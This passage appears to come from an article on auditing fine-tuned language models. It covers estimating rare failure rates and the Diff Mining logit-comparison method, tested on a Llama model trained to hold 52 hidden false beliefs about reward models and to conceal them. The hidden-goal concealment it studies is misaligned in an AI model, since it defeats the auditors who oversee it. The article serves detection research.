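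A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example of how such a line can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose a model calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe copy says only "numbskull". Mixing in the copy makes only "numbskull" more common, so following the line back to the original model gives a rate of one in a million. The true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

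The commenter suggests capping the factor by which each token's probability can rise above its value under the original model. The probability of any event can then grow by at most the product of the caps. With a cap of 2 on each of 100 tokens, that product is about 10³⁰, so the commenter also proposes varying the cap and allowing large changes only where they help cause a failure. Nobody has shown that the straight-line trend would hold with this change.

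### Reading the differences without sampling

*Diff Mining* avoids incoherent output because it doesn't generate text. Kocher and colleagues run a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web pages and compare their logits at each position. With the recommended settings, the program processes the first 30 positions of 1,000 pages, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. A token can have a high count even if it is far too unlikely to be sampled.

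Counting how often each token makes the list across positions separates consistent shifts from random errors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would make the list by chance at 0.1 per cent of positions. Kocher and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. "AI" made the list at 61 per cent of positions, "Kotlin" at 15 per cent and "chocolate" at 12.5 per cent. One of the beliefs was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and another concerned the programming language Kotlin. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

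The choice of text affects what the method finds. On multilingual text, it turned up many words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. On maths problems, it turned up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that are the same at every position. "XYZ" appeared in the list at 10 per cent of positions on web text, and on maths problems the code fragments "addCriterion" and ".scalamwamba" ranked above "chocolate". These may be under-trained tokens or by-products of tuning like the offset described in *ECHO*. An auditor has to recognise which frequent tokens are meaningful, which is easier for someone who already knows the answer. A word like "chocolate" also doesn't show what the model believes about the topic, only what the topic is.

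To test whether the token lists were useful in practice, Kocher and colleagues had an AI agent try to work out what a small model had learned from false documents about baking. The agent could question both versions of the model, and it did better when it also had the token list. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the task harder, but the lists remained more useful than those from an earlier method based on the models' internal activations.
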